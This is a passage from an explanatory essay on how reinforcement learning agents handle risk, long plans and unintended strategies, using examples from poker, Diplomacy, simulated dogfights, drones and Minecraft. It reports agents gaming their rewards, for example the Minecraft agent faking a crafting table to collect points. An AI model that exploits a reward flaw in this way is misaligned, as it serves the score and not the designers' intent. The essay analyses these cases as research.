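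Libratus's most discussed habit was the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. In an online question-and-answer session in *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus could bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown later recalled that Libratus would go all-in on a pot of 100 to 200 dollars. An opponent with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes trying to decide whether it was bluffing. Strong players had avoided such bets partly because they associated them with bad players, who go all-in for no reason.

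A simplified last round of betting shows why a huge bet can be sound. Suppose the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and bets b into a pot of P. The opponent has to risk b to win P + b. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent if the share of bluffs among the bettor's bets is

b/(P + 2b)

A balanced player bluffs with one third of its pot-sized bets. When it bets 20 times the pot, 49 percent of its bets are bluffs, almost as many as it makes with a winning hand. The opponent may lose a large sum by calling, but can't gain on average by always folding or always calling. People find it difficult to get these proportions right. According to Sandholm and Brown, a human player can manage one or two bet sizes in a given situation, while Libratus could balance ten.

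The poker program Libratus was described as "risk-neutral" because it always tried to maximise its expected winnings. This made it far more aggressive than people in some situations and more passive in others. Losing one large pot matters little when the result is averaged over 120,000 hands. A professional playing with personal savings has good reason to care about a single hand, so may be right to bet less.

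Libratus was designed to keep its exploitability low, which is another kind of risk. Brown and Sandholm define exploitability as how much more a strategy would lose on average than perfect play would, when each faces the opponent that does best against it. The design still allowed large swings from the luck of the cards.

Libratus is also only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Brown and Sandholm trained it with a form of regret minimisation, although Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network agent trained by reinforcement learning. The program played simulated games against itself and calculated what one player would have earned by taking other actions. It then chose actions more often if they would have earned more than its earlier play, a difference called regret. This resembles trial and error, but it requires the rules of the game and a way to go back and try other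 moves, which most reinforcement learning agents do not have. The designers also selected most of the bet sizes it could consider in its overall strategy.

### All-in openings in Diplomacy

Diplodocus is closer to the other agents in this respect, since it learned a value function through self-play reinforcement learning. It plays no-press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres and players may not talk to each other. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained it to earn a high score while staying reasonably close to human play (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022).

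Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, described some of Diplodocus's strategies to Dharna and colleagues. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mostly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking Germany's weak western border. Most French players left it alone because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat to them. In one game as England, Diplodocus gave up its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

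Zijlstra suspected that experienced players could improve their average results by adopting the German opening, but still would not play it in full. Experts learn to wait, see who seems friendly and then commit, which gives more consistent results. Zijlstra hated the idea of throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone well. Dharna and colleagues conclude that people keep a safety margin, while reinforcement learning gains extra reward by using up that margin.

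The scoring rule offers a further explanation for the gambles. If nobody wins outright by controlling 18 centres, a player with Cᵢ centres scores

Cᵢ²/(C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

Squaring the centre counts rewards gambling. Suppose three rivals share the remaining centres about equally. A player with 5 centres then scores about 8 percent, and a player with 10 scores about 34 percent. A coin toss between 0 and 10 centres averages 17 percent, about twice the score for a certain 5. An agent trained on this score, or a person trying to maximise its average, should take many risks that look unwise to someone counting centres.

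Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a tournament with 62 human players. Training kept Diplodocus-High closer to human play. Each game had one agent and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14 percent. Over 50 games each, Diplodocus-High averaged 27 percent and Diplodocus-Low 26 percent, both with a standard error of 4 points. Because of this uncertainty, Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that either version is better than the best human players.

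Three experts also reviewed anonymised games. One called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring". The same expert thought Diplodocus-Low was exceptional but "goes for broke a bit too much" for tournaments. Another found Diplodocus-Low very weak because it kept leaving its own position for adventures that generally failed, while the third found it very strong.

The comparison supports part of Dharna and colleagues' argument, since the version with more freedom to depart from human play seemed to two of the three experts to take more risks. The two versions scored almost the same, so there is no sign that the extra risk improved results. Zijlstra's stories of successful gambles do not show how often such gambles failed.

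Neither program exploited a flaw in its task, and neither did AlphaGo when it played Move 37, so these games are evidence about how programs handle thin margins but not about whether they exploit loopholes.

### What risk management can mean for an agent

For an agent trained on expected return, managing risk means estimating how likely each action is to end badly and taking the risk only when the average gain exceeds the average loss. This can still be difficult. If the aircraft in the example could sense the wind, the best policy would be to fly low when calm air kept the crash risk at 0.1 percent and climb when gusts raised it to 1 percent.

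The same calculation can make an agent careful while it exploits a loophole. Suppose the designers never wanted the agent to fly low, the crash risk is 0.4 percent, and crashing has no explicit penalty. Flying low carelessly is worth 107 points. If the agent can reduce the risk to 0.1 percent by giving up 0.1 points per step, flying low carefully is worth 127. The agent would therefore benefit from learning the extra control, although nobody rewarded safety directly. A crash ends the agent's chance to collect more reward, so a loophole that yields a lot of reward makes survival more valuable.

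A low crash rate on its own is weak evidence that an agent manages risk, because the agent may have had no reason to go near the danger. Better evidence would show the agent taking a risk when the extra reward justifies it and backing away when failure becomes more likely or more heavily penalized. The agent weighs failure only by its effect on reward. A crash in simulation loses the agent the rest of one episode out of perhaps millions, while a pilot who makes the same mistake may die, so a safety margin that is right for the agent can be much too thin for the pilot.

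## Can agents combine planning, timing and ground avoidance in flight?

In a simulated aerial gunfight, an agent has to maneuver into position over many seconds, hold its aim for a second or two and avoid the ground throughout. The task therefore tests long-term planning, precise timing and risk management together. The best-documented example is AlphaDogfight, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between November 2019 and August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 against one opponent at a time.

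Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules. A program could move the throttle and the control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. There was no trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

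D = (3000 − d)/2500

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft that went below the hard deck, set at 1,000 feet, lost. A program therefore won if it shot its opponent down or if its opponent breached the deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### The hard-deck lure

Because both kinds of win counted the same, a program could in principle win without firing. It could fly low, draw its opponent into a dive, and level out just above 1,000 feet while the opponent dropped below that limit. To do this, it would have to give up height for many seconds before gaining anything. It would also have to judge how much height each aircraft needed to level out, and avoid dropping below the limit too.

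The timing must be exact, as a rough calculation shows. An aircraft flying at speed V and pulling n times the force of gravity levels out along a curve with a radius of about V²/(g(n − 1)). At 600 feet per second and n = 7, the radius is about 1,860 feet, and levelling out from a 45-degree dive takes about 550 feet of height. In that dive the aircraft descends at 424 feet per second, so an opponent that reacts half a second late levels out about 210 feet lower than one that reacts on time.

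Whether the lure is worth trying depends on the alternative. Let q be the chance that an attempt sends the opponent through the deck, p the chance that the agent goes through instead, and w the chance that the agent wins if neither happens. Trying the lure raises the agent's chance of winning if q + (1 − p − q)w is greater than w, which simplifies to

q/p > w/(1 − w)

In an even fight, the lure helps the agent if the opponent breaches the deck more often than the agent does. If the agent normally wins four fights in five, the opponent must breach the deck more than four times as often as the agent for the lure to help. The lure is therefore most useful to a weak agent, or to one whose opponent is bad at avoiding the ground.

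Under the contest's rules, an agent could win by using the lure, but the reward supplied with the simulator counted only gun damage. An agent trained on that reward alone would have received nothing for the lure. Lockheed Martin's team, however, wrote its own reward, as all teams were allowed to do.

### PHANG-MAN

Lockheed's program, PHANG-MAN, came second. It consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth, the policy selector, that chose between them ten times per second:

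- Control Zone tried to get behind the opponent and stay where the opponent could not shake it off.
- Aggressive Shooter attacked from any direction and earned more for shots at close range.
- Conservative Shooter also attacked from any direction, but earned the same across most of the gun's range, so it held a firing position even when it was doing little damage.

Pope and colleagues relied heavily on shaping rewards, because an untrained agent might never point its nose within a degree of a moving target. Their Control Zone agent, for example, earned reward at every step for pointing at the opponent from behind, and lost reward when the opponent did the same. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), the organisers' account, DeMay, White and colleagues warn that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. They trained their own agents with self-play and a curriculum.

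All three of Lockheed's low-level policies also had a deck penalty. At a height of h feet it was

r = −4/(1 + e^((h − 1300)/20))

per step. This is negligible above 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at 1,200 feet, so the agent started to lose reward well before it reached the deck. A good shot earned each of these policies less than 4 per step, which made shooting from below 1,200 feet a poor trade.

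Pope and colleagues gave the policy selector the same penalty, although each low-level policy had already learned to avoid the deck. They were concerned that the selector would learn risky combinations. For example, one policy might start a dive that it could have finished safely, and the selector might then switch to another policy that was less prepared for it.

The team tested 13 versions of the program in 100 fights each against three opponents it had built. The table shows the total results for some of these versions.

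| Version | Deck penalty for the selector | Wins | Wins by deck | Losses | Losses by deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 157 | 8 | 105 | 5 |
| 9b (entered in the final) | Yes | 191 | 8 | 57 | 0 |
| 10 | No | 150 | 6 | 59 | 3 |
| 11a | Yes | 179 | 14 | 60 | 0 |
| 11b | Yes | 184 | 6 | 58 | 3 |
| All 13 versions | | 2,189 | 86 | 984 | 30 |

The deck decided fewer than 4 percent of the fights that had a winner. Version 10, whose selector had no deck penalty, lost three fights by hitting the deck, the same number as version 11b, whose selector had one. Version 10 also lacked the small reward for pointing at the opponent, so the penalty was not the only difference between them, but the results give no sign that the extra penalty was necessary. Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Version 1 was one of the three opponents, and when it fought a copy of itself, it won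 58 times and lost 18, although two copies of the same program should come out about even.

The 86 wins by deck aren't evidence that PHANG-MAN lured anyone, because its reward gave no credit for an opponent's breach and an opponent can fly too low by mistake. Pope and colleagues mention one training opponent that forced many deck hits, which persuaded them that PHANG-MAN needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. They don't say whether that opponent had learned to force them.

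PHANG-MAN is also weak evidence that training can discover a long plan. With γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions per second, the low-level policies had a look-ahead of about two seconds, and a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1 percent of its value. The selector made fewer decisions per second, so its look-ahead was about ten seconds, but it could only choose between existing policies. Getting behind an opponent can take much longer than two seconds, and Control Zone learned to do it because the designers, advised by fighter pilots, had rewarded each stage of the approach.

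### Heron's head-on attacks

The winner was Falco, an agent from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Falco trained for about five weeks through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents. In the last rounds it beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed by 16 to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths for Falco against other programs.

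Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Two aircraft that approach each other at 600 feet per second cross the whole gun zone in about two seconds. The attack therefore requires very precise aim but only a short plan, so even an agent with PHANG-MAN's look-ahead could learn it.

Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, attributed part of its success to making only about ten decisions per second, while most competitors seemed to make 50. Bell told Aviation Today that an agent that adjusts its controls less often has to choose a path that will keep the opponent in the cone for the next three seconds. This made Falco's flying smoother and its aim steadier.

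Against Falco, PHANG-MAN fired 7 percent more shots but from farther away, and it often broke off its attack inside 800 feet. Many of these fights ended with Falco almost out of health. Pope and colleagues suspect the cause was in training, where they gave the aircraft ten times their normal health to make fights last longer. This may have taught PHANG-MAN to value its next position over immediate damage.

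Their reward formulas suggest another cause. Below 1,950 feet, they multiplied the reward for a shot by

1/(1 + e^(−(d − 1000)/50))

which is only 2 percent at 800 feet. The contest's damage rate at that distance was 0.88, close to its maximum. The penalty for getting shot had a different cut-off and still applied almost in full. Breaking off was therefore a sensible way to earn reward, but a bad way to win. In a straight head-on pass at constant speed, the part of the gun zone inside 800 feet accounts for about 23 percent of the damage an aircraft can do.

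#### Were these attacks unintended?

In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out head-on attacks. The AlphaDogfight simulation did not enforce these limits, and DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said that both aircraft routinely broke them.

However, the limits are safety rules for training, and Aviation Week notes they would not apply in real combat. Banger said the limits build habits that made a pilot uncomfortable with shots Falco would take. Pilots also have a practical reason to keep their distance. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

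Falco's tactic surprised people who had studied how pilots fight. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), whose entry came sixth, had interviewed fighter pilots and learned that the key to a dogfight was getting behind the opponent and staying there. GTRI (2020) describes Falco's head-on shots as difficult and not typical of pilots. Agents trained in this way may tend towards such shots, since the self-play agent in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) also tended to point its nose at the opponent as quickly as possible.

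The designers would not want to patch out the head-on attacks. Heron wanted to win, the rules allowed the attacks, and Banger said that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots. The attacks are more like AlphaGo's Move 37 than the CoastRunners boat's circling, although the simulation left out some of the danger. An air force would have to change Falco's behaviour before using it as a sparring partner for human pilots.

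Falco's 5–0 win also depended on receiving the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the physical strain of hard turns.

#### Learning to stay above the deck

The contest's agents had trouble avoiding the ground. In the first trial, many struggled simply to fly. Even on the last day, one of the four remaining programs crashed three times. Bell said that Heron's earlier agents had breached the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations, and that the company focused on reducing this to zero for the final.

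In the fifth fight, a human pilot, Banger, tried something close to the lure. He took the combat down towards the minimum altitude, and Bell thought he was trying to exploit this old weakness. Falco stayed above that altitude and won. By the formula above, the lure was no longer worthwhile because q had fallen to nearly zero.

### Dive and Chase

In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024), the agent's tactic exploits an opponent that avoids the ground too predictably. The agent also flew a simulated F-16, but it made one decision per second, choosing from eight ready-made manoeuvres such as a climb or a split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a dive to reverse direction. The opponent followed fixed rules, including one that made it climb whenever it fell below 1,000 metres.

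The agent earned 20 points if the opponent failed and lost 20 if it failed itself. Flying below 10 metres counted as failure. Unlike PHANG-MAN's reward, this one would have given the agent points for luring an opponent into the ground, but the climbing rule made that difficult, and the agent learned to exploit the rule instead.

In the fight that Han and colleagues analyse, both aircraft start at 5,000 metres. For 110 seconds the agent keeps choosing manoeuvres that lose height, and the opponent follows it down. Close to 1,000 metres, a rule forces the opponent to climb. The agent has no such rule, so it can get behind the climbing aircraft and attack, and it wins after 169 seconds.

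The next table shows how the agent did against opponents with and without the climbing rule. The escape rule made an opponent loop or dive when the agent was about to get behind it.

| Opponent's rules | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 30.5% |
| Escape only | 56.5% | 30.5% |
| Climb only | 70.75% | 15.25% |
| Both | 85.5% | 9.5% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to exploit the opponent's height protection. The figures fit this explanation but are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because the agent had trained only against an opponent with both rules and may have done worse against the others because they were unfamiliar.

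The agent is very unlikely to have descended for 110 seconds in order to set a trap. With γ = 0.95 and one decision per second, it looked ahead about 20 seconds. At the start of the fight, 20 points for a win 169 seconds later were worth about 0.003 points, while a better angle on the opponent could earn up to 1 point every second. More probably, the agent descended because losing height gave it speed and a tighter turn, which Han and colleagues observed in another fight. It could have learned separately during training what to do when the opponent reached 1,000 metres.

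Even so, the agent combined low flying with well-timed changes of manoeuvre, and its tactic depended on a safety feature. Han and colleagues were pleased with it and present it as a novel tactic against an opponent built on expert knowledge. It is therefore another unexpected strategy that the designers did not want to remove.

### Diving at the target

Lehman, Hackett and Valasek's *Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking* describes an agent whose designers did object to what it learned. The agent flew a small simulated drone with a camera fixed to its side. It earned more reward the closer a ground target was to the centre of the picture, and the episode ended if the target left the picture. The designers wanted the drone to circle the target, but it dived at the target instead. The usual graphs of reward and episode length did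 not reveal the problem.

A penalty for losing too much height made dives much rarer. But episodes still lasted only about 400 steps, and the drone often dived towards the target and stopped short of hitting it. The agent made 100 decisions per second and a turn took several seconds, so it had to keep choosing to turn for hundreds of steps before its situation improved.

Lehman and colleagues eventually left most of the flying to a conventional controller, and the agent chose only how steeply to bank, twice per second. With these changes and the earlier ones, episodes became about 49 times longer and the drone no longer hit the ground.

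Diving was unwanted, but it probably didn't earn the highest return. The agent earned reward for as long as it kept the target in view, so circling should have earned far more. In this task, the agent planned poorly and avoided the ground poorly for the same reason, which was that it failed to connect a turn with its later benefit.

#### Making ground avoidance the whole task

Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to take control of a jet trainer that is about to hit terrain. Rare accidents are hard to learn from, so they searched a terrain map for situations with ground 750 to 2,000 metres ahead and started the training episodes there. The agent lost 250 points for a collision, as many as it could earn for a perfect flight. It earned reward for level flight only when its path was clear of terrain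 for the next ten seconds.

Experts at the manufacturer, Turkish Aerospace, approved of the resulting manoeuvres. The paper includes graphs of an example rescue but no success rates, so we can't tell how reliable the system is. It also shows how much designers may have to set up before an agent gets enough practice near the ground.

Other designers do not leave ground avoidance to the agent. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), the agent learns only how to engage an opponent. Hand-written rules handle collision avoidance and the altitude stays constant, so the agent could not discover how to lure an opponent into the ground.

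### Walls, gates and nets

Small drones are a closer match to the lure. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained one drone to catch another in a net. Each drone lost 30 points for crashing or leaving the arena. When the pursuer made a catch, it gained 10 points and the evader lost 10. Neither drone gained points if the other crashed. Gavin and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted the drones to chase and evade rather than force each other to crash.

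Gavin and colleagues also had to deal with an unwanted strategy. The evader could quickly learn to fly close to the walls, where the pursuer tended not to follow. The pursuer's caution made sense, since a catch was worth attempting only if it was more than three times as likely as a crash. To discourage the strategy, they penalised the evader, but not the pursuer, for entering a strip along each wall.

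Of these flying agents, the evader comes closest to meeting all three demands through an unwanted strategy. Flying beside a wall requires precise control, and a mistake ends the episode. But it doesn't require a long plan, because the evader is safer as soon as it reaches the wall. At 100 decisions per second and γ = 0.99, it looked ahead only about one second. Gavin and colleagues don't report how often the strategy appeared or how much reward it earned.

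The rule about crashes still left the evader some incentive to make pursuers crash, because a crashed pursuer can no longer catch anyone. In the larger arena, a simple pursuer that flew straight at its target crashed in 73.5 percent of episodes against the learned evader, which itself crashed in only 0.3 percent. Those crashes could have resulted from luring, but the pursuer ignored the walls and also crashed in 53.2 percent of episodes against an evader that followed a simple formula. A pursuer that had learned to avoid crashes crashed in 17.2 percent of episodes against the learned evader.

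Drone racing provides better evidence that agents adjust their risks. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other without directly rewarding speed. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. If a crash ended its race, it lost 2 points and could earn no further reward.

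In simulation, the drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active rival and 5.3 after the rival had crashed. At the last gate, the speeds were 8.3 and 5.4 metres per second. Once the rival was out, the drone could collect the leader's rewards without hurrying, so flying fast only added risk. An agent that weighs extra reward against the chance of failure should slow down in that situation.

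The racing drones also learned to block. In one real race, the leader swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. A crashed rival guarantees the leader's rewards, so the incentive resembles the one behind the hard-deck lure. But Pasumarti and colleagues describe the manoeuvre as good racing in defence of a narrow lead. One collision isn't enough to tell whether training had reinforced causing crashes or only staying in front.

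Their drone was less careful with unfamiliar opponents. It crashed in all three real races against one opponent that flew badly, twice when it was clearly ahead. It had learned a safety margin that suited the opponents it met in training.

### Larger aircraft in live flight

DARPA's work after AlphaDogfight moved from simulation to a full-size aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a process that begins in a digital test environment, uses the VISTA to explore new AI behaviours, and ends with flight tests of uncrewed systems. An agent would more likely discover a lure in simulation than in a live aircraft, because trial and error in flight could destroy the aircraft with each failed attempt.

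Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* reports a live test in China between two small uncrewed aircraft, one flown by AI and the other by a human on the ground. The human tried the lure, diving in the hope that the AI would follow and crash. The AI did not follow, but moved into an ambush position and won the fight within 90 seconds. As with Falco, this shows an agent resisting the lure, not inventing it.

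### The missing case

A brief search found no documented flying agent that combined planning, timing and ground avoidance in a strategy its designers did not want. Such an agent may still exist, and few of the known experiments gave one much chance to appear. PHANG-MAN earned no reward when an opponent breached the deck, and Gavin and colleagues deliberately withheld the equivalent reward. Heron trained its agents to stop breaching the deck, which also made it less useful for opponents to try to lure them below it.

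Outside flight, agents have learned to win by making their opponents fail, but without a long plan. According to AIhub, the adversary in two of Gleave and colleagues' humanoid contests won without standing up or touching its opponent.

The hard-deck lure could be tested directly with existing technology. Designers could reward an AlphaDogfight agent equally for either kind of win and train it against opponents that sometimes misjudge their height. At 50 decisions per second, they would also need to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.999 to extend the look-ahead from two seconds to 20. To tell whether the agent was luring opponents or merely benefiting from their mistakes, they could train a second agent without the reward for deck wins and compare how often each agent's opponents hit the deck.

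## When does training miss a strategy that would pay more?

An agent that never learns the hard-deck lure may have had nothing to gain from it, or it may have missed a strategy that would have earned more reward. The strong claim, that training finds whichever strategy earns the most reward, rules out the second possibility. A well-known theorem also rules out such a miss, but only for one algorithm and under conditions that no practical training run meets.

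### The guarantee for Q-learning

Q-learning is the algorithm that learned the path along the cliff edge. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that its estimates Q(s, a) of the return from each action converge to the true values with probability 1. The agent can then earn the highest possible return by always taking the action with the highest estimate. The proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and it assumes a table with a separate entry for every pair of situation and action. It also needs two conditions:

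- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation without limit.
- The step size α of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate. For each entry, Σα must be infinite and Σα² finite.

The first condition allows an estimate to move any distance from its starting value, and the second makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. Setting α to 1/n at an entry's nth update satisfies both.

When these conditions hold, the strong claim is true for both loopholes and intended strategies. But the theorem puts no limit on how much training this may take. Real training runs end, and most agents explore less as training goes on, so an agent may try a crucial action only a few times or never.

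With a neural network, the guarantee doesn't hold even if training never ends. A network uses the same parameters for every situation, so correcting one estimate changes others. Suppose a network with a single parameter w outputs the value w for one situation and 2w for the next, after which the episode ends. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.99, an update in the first situation moves w towards 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w, which is further from 0. If training updates the first situation more than about four times as often as the second, w grows without limit.

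Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have weaker guarantees of finding the highest-reward strategy, because they improve the policy through small changes and can get stuck in a local optimum.

### The combination lock

A lock with 20 steps shows how slow the search can be. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, and it gets a reward only if all 20 choices are right. Random play succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. An agent trained for 5 million steps plays 250,000 episodes, which gives it a 21 percent chance of seeing the reward at least once. Until it does, every episode returns zero, so no learning rule can tell from the reward which choices were better.

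A reward at the halfway point splits the task into two searches, each with about a one in a thousand chance of success. The next table assumes that the agent plays each stretch without mistakes after succeeding at it once.

| When the lock pays | Average number of episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After step 20 only | 1,048,576 |
| After steps 10 and 20 | 2,048 |
| After every fifth step | 128 |
| After every step | 40 |

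In practice, the agent has to keep exploring in the second half without making mistakes in the first. If it picks a random action 10 percent of the time, it gets through ten familiar steps in only 60 percent of episodes, so the second search takes about 1,700 episodes instead of 1,024.

The search gets harder if the wrong action at the first step earns a small immediate reward. The agent soon learns to take that action and makes the right first move only when it explores, about 5 percent of the time. Its chance of opening the lock falls to about one in ten million per episode, however large the final reward is.

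### The effective horizon

Most tasks are much easier than the lock. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps. PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) both found the best policy in under 1.5 million steps.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) studied what determines whether training finds the best policy, using 155 environments taken from Atari games, the Procgen collection of video games, and grid worlds. The researchers listed every situation in each environment so they could calculate the best policy and check whether training had found it. Within 5 million steps, the PPO algorithm missed the best policy in 60 environments and DQN missed it in 38. Both algorithms missed it in 36.

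These counts are unusually direct evidence against the strong claim. The environments had ordinary rewards and no planted loopholes, but a learning algorithm does not distinguish intended strategies from unintended ones. The episodes also lasted only 10 to 200 steps, and nothing in the environments was random. However, a training budget of 5 million steps is small by current standards.

Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that random play is often a good guide to the best policy. They rated each action by the average return an agent gets if it takes that action and then acts at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the highest-rated action is the best possible policy. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

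They generalised this observation with a simple search method:

1. From the current situation, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random to the end of the episode. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the process from the next situation.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, which equals T²Aᴴ if

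H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the method at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an agent would have to search exhaustively, with the random playouts converted into equivalent steps.

In the lock, the right first action followed by random play succeeds once in 524,288 attempts. The method therefore needs roughly that many playouts, and H is about 20, the full length of the lock. If the lock instead gives 1 point for every right choice, all awarded at the end, a right first choice raises the average score from 9.5 to 10.5, and a hundred playouts of each action are enough to detect the difference. H falls to about 8, although the agent waits just as long for its reward.

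A long wait for the reward therefore doesn't by itself stop training from finding a strategy. Training misses a strategy when its early steps bring no advantage unless nearly all the later steps are right too. The StarCraft agents that walked off the field had an easy search because any drift towards the boundary improved their chances. The hard-deck lure is probably harder to find, since an aircraft that dives and then moves its controls at random will usually hit the deck itself.

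The effective horizon predicted how long training would take better than earlier measures did. Its rank correlation with the number of steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for the next best measure. Its typical error was still large, a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

It also predicted, with 86 percent accuracy for both algorithms, whether training would succeed. For PPO, that is much better than always guessing success, which would be right 61 percent of the time. The result is less impressive for DQN, because always guessing success would be right 75 percent of the time and two older measures reached 85 percent. Predictions of how much shaping rewards would speed up training were weaker, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

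Calculating the measure requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for a flight simulator. The measure also ignores generalisation, a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments with random events. It reports levels of the games Climber and CoinRun that none of four algorithms solved within 5 million steps.

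### Ghost crafting in Minecraft

Minecraft provides a real example of misplaced reward. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play the game with a keyboard and mouse. The agents had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. They earned reward for each item along the way, including 1 point for a crafting table, 1 for a wooden pickaxe and 4 for an iron one.

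In this project, an agent learned to fake its crafting table, and Dharna and colleagues explain how the trick works. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled the crafting grid, the item still appears in the inventory. This uses no materials, but the reward program counted the item anyway.

The fake table earned 1 point. In the published reward list, the items that require a real table, from the wooden pickaxe to the iron one, are worth 20 points together, and diamonds add more. The list also gives points for only one crafting table, so an agent that had already faked one would presumably have earned nothing for making a real one. Without that intermediate reward, it would have had to make the table, place it and craft a pickaxe before its next reward.

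The result depended heavily on the policy the agent started with.

| Starting policy | Reward after training | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Imitation of about 70,000 hours of online videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of episodes |

The agent that started from early-game videos did not get stuck on the fake-table trick. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' hypothesis that these videos repeatedly show people making tables and simple tools properly, which made the agent more likely to make a real table and discover what it was good for. From then on, an episode with a fake table earned less than one with a real table, so training discouraged the trick.

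The two accounts don't fit together well. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers mainly blamed faking when the agent in the table's second row failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that this agent learned to mine iron ore, which takes a stone pickaxe, and got stuck at smelting the ore. The accounts may describe different runs. Ghost crafting is good evidence that a small reward can block a larger one, but it can't explain the whole gap between 13 and 25 points.

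The Minecraft runs also show that training can erase a skill before the skill earns any reward. The researchers penalised the agent for drifting from its starting policy, and gradually relaxed the penalty. Without the penalty, even the agent with the early-game start never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had probably lost the ability to make a pickaxe while learning to chop wood, because it had not yet been rewarded for making one.

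A starting policy that is better at the first steps can still lead to worse results later in training. A third starting policy had imitated people building houses, and it made 213 times as many crafting tables as the policy trained on all the videos. In preliminary runs it was ahead at first, but the early-game starting policy overtook it after 800,000 episodes.

### Learning to fly slowly first

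A sensible reward can also leave an agent stuck in a local optimum. Penicka, Song and colleagues (*Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments*, 2022) trained drones to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible without hitting obstacles. The drone earned reward for progress along a path from a conventional planner and lost 10 points for a collision. When they trained on this reward directly, the drone got stuck in local optima and crashed more often. The path was planned without considering how a fast drone moves, and high speed makes a narrow gap harder to fly through.

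Penicka and colleagues solved the problem with a two-stage curriculum. In the first stage, the drone earned full reward only if it flew at 1 to 2 metres per second and stayed within 30 centimetres of the path. Each metre per second above the limit divided the reward for progress by ten. Once the drone could pass every gate, they removed the limits and trained it for speed. In a more realistic simulator, the final policies completed all 30 runs on each of 13 test courses, and a real drone reached 42 kilometres per hour.

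The final reward and the best policy were the same with or without the slow stage, which changed only the sequence of policies the agent passed through during training. A risky exploit could need the same kind of help, because a clumsy attempt at it earns less reward than not trying. Designers who add a curriculum to teach safe, precise control may therefore make such exploits easier to learn.

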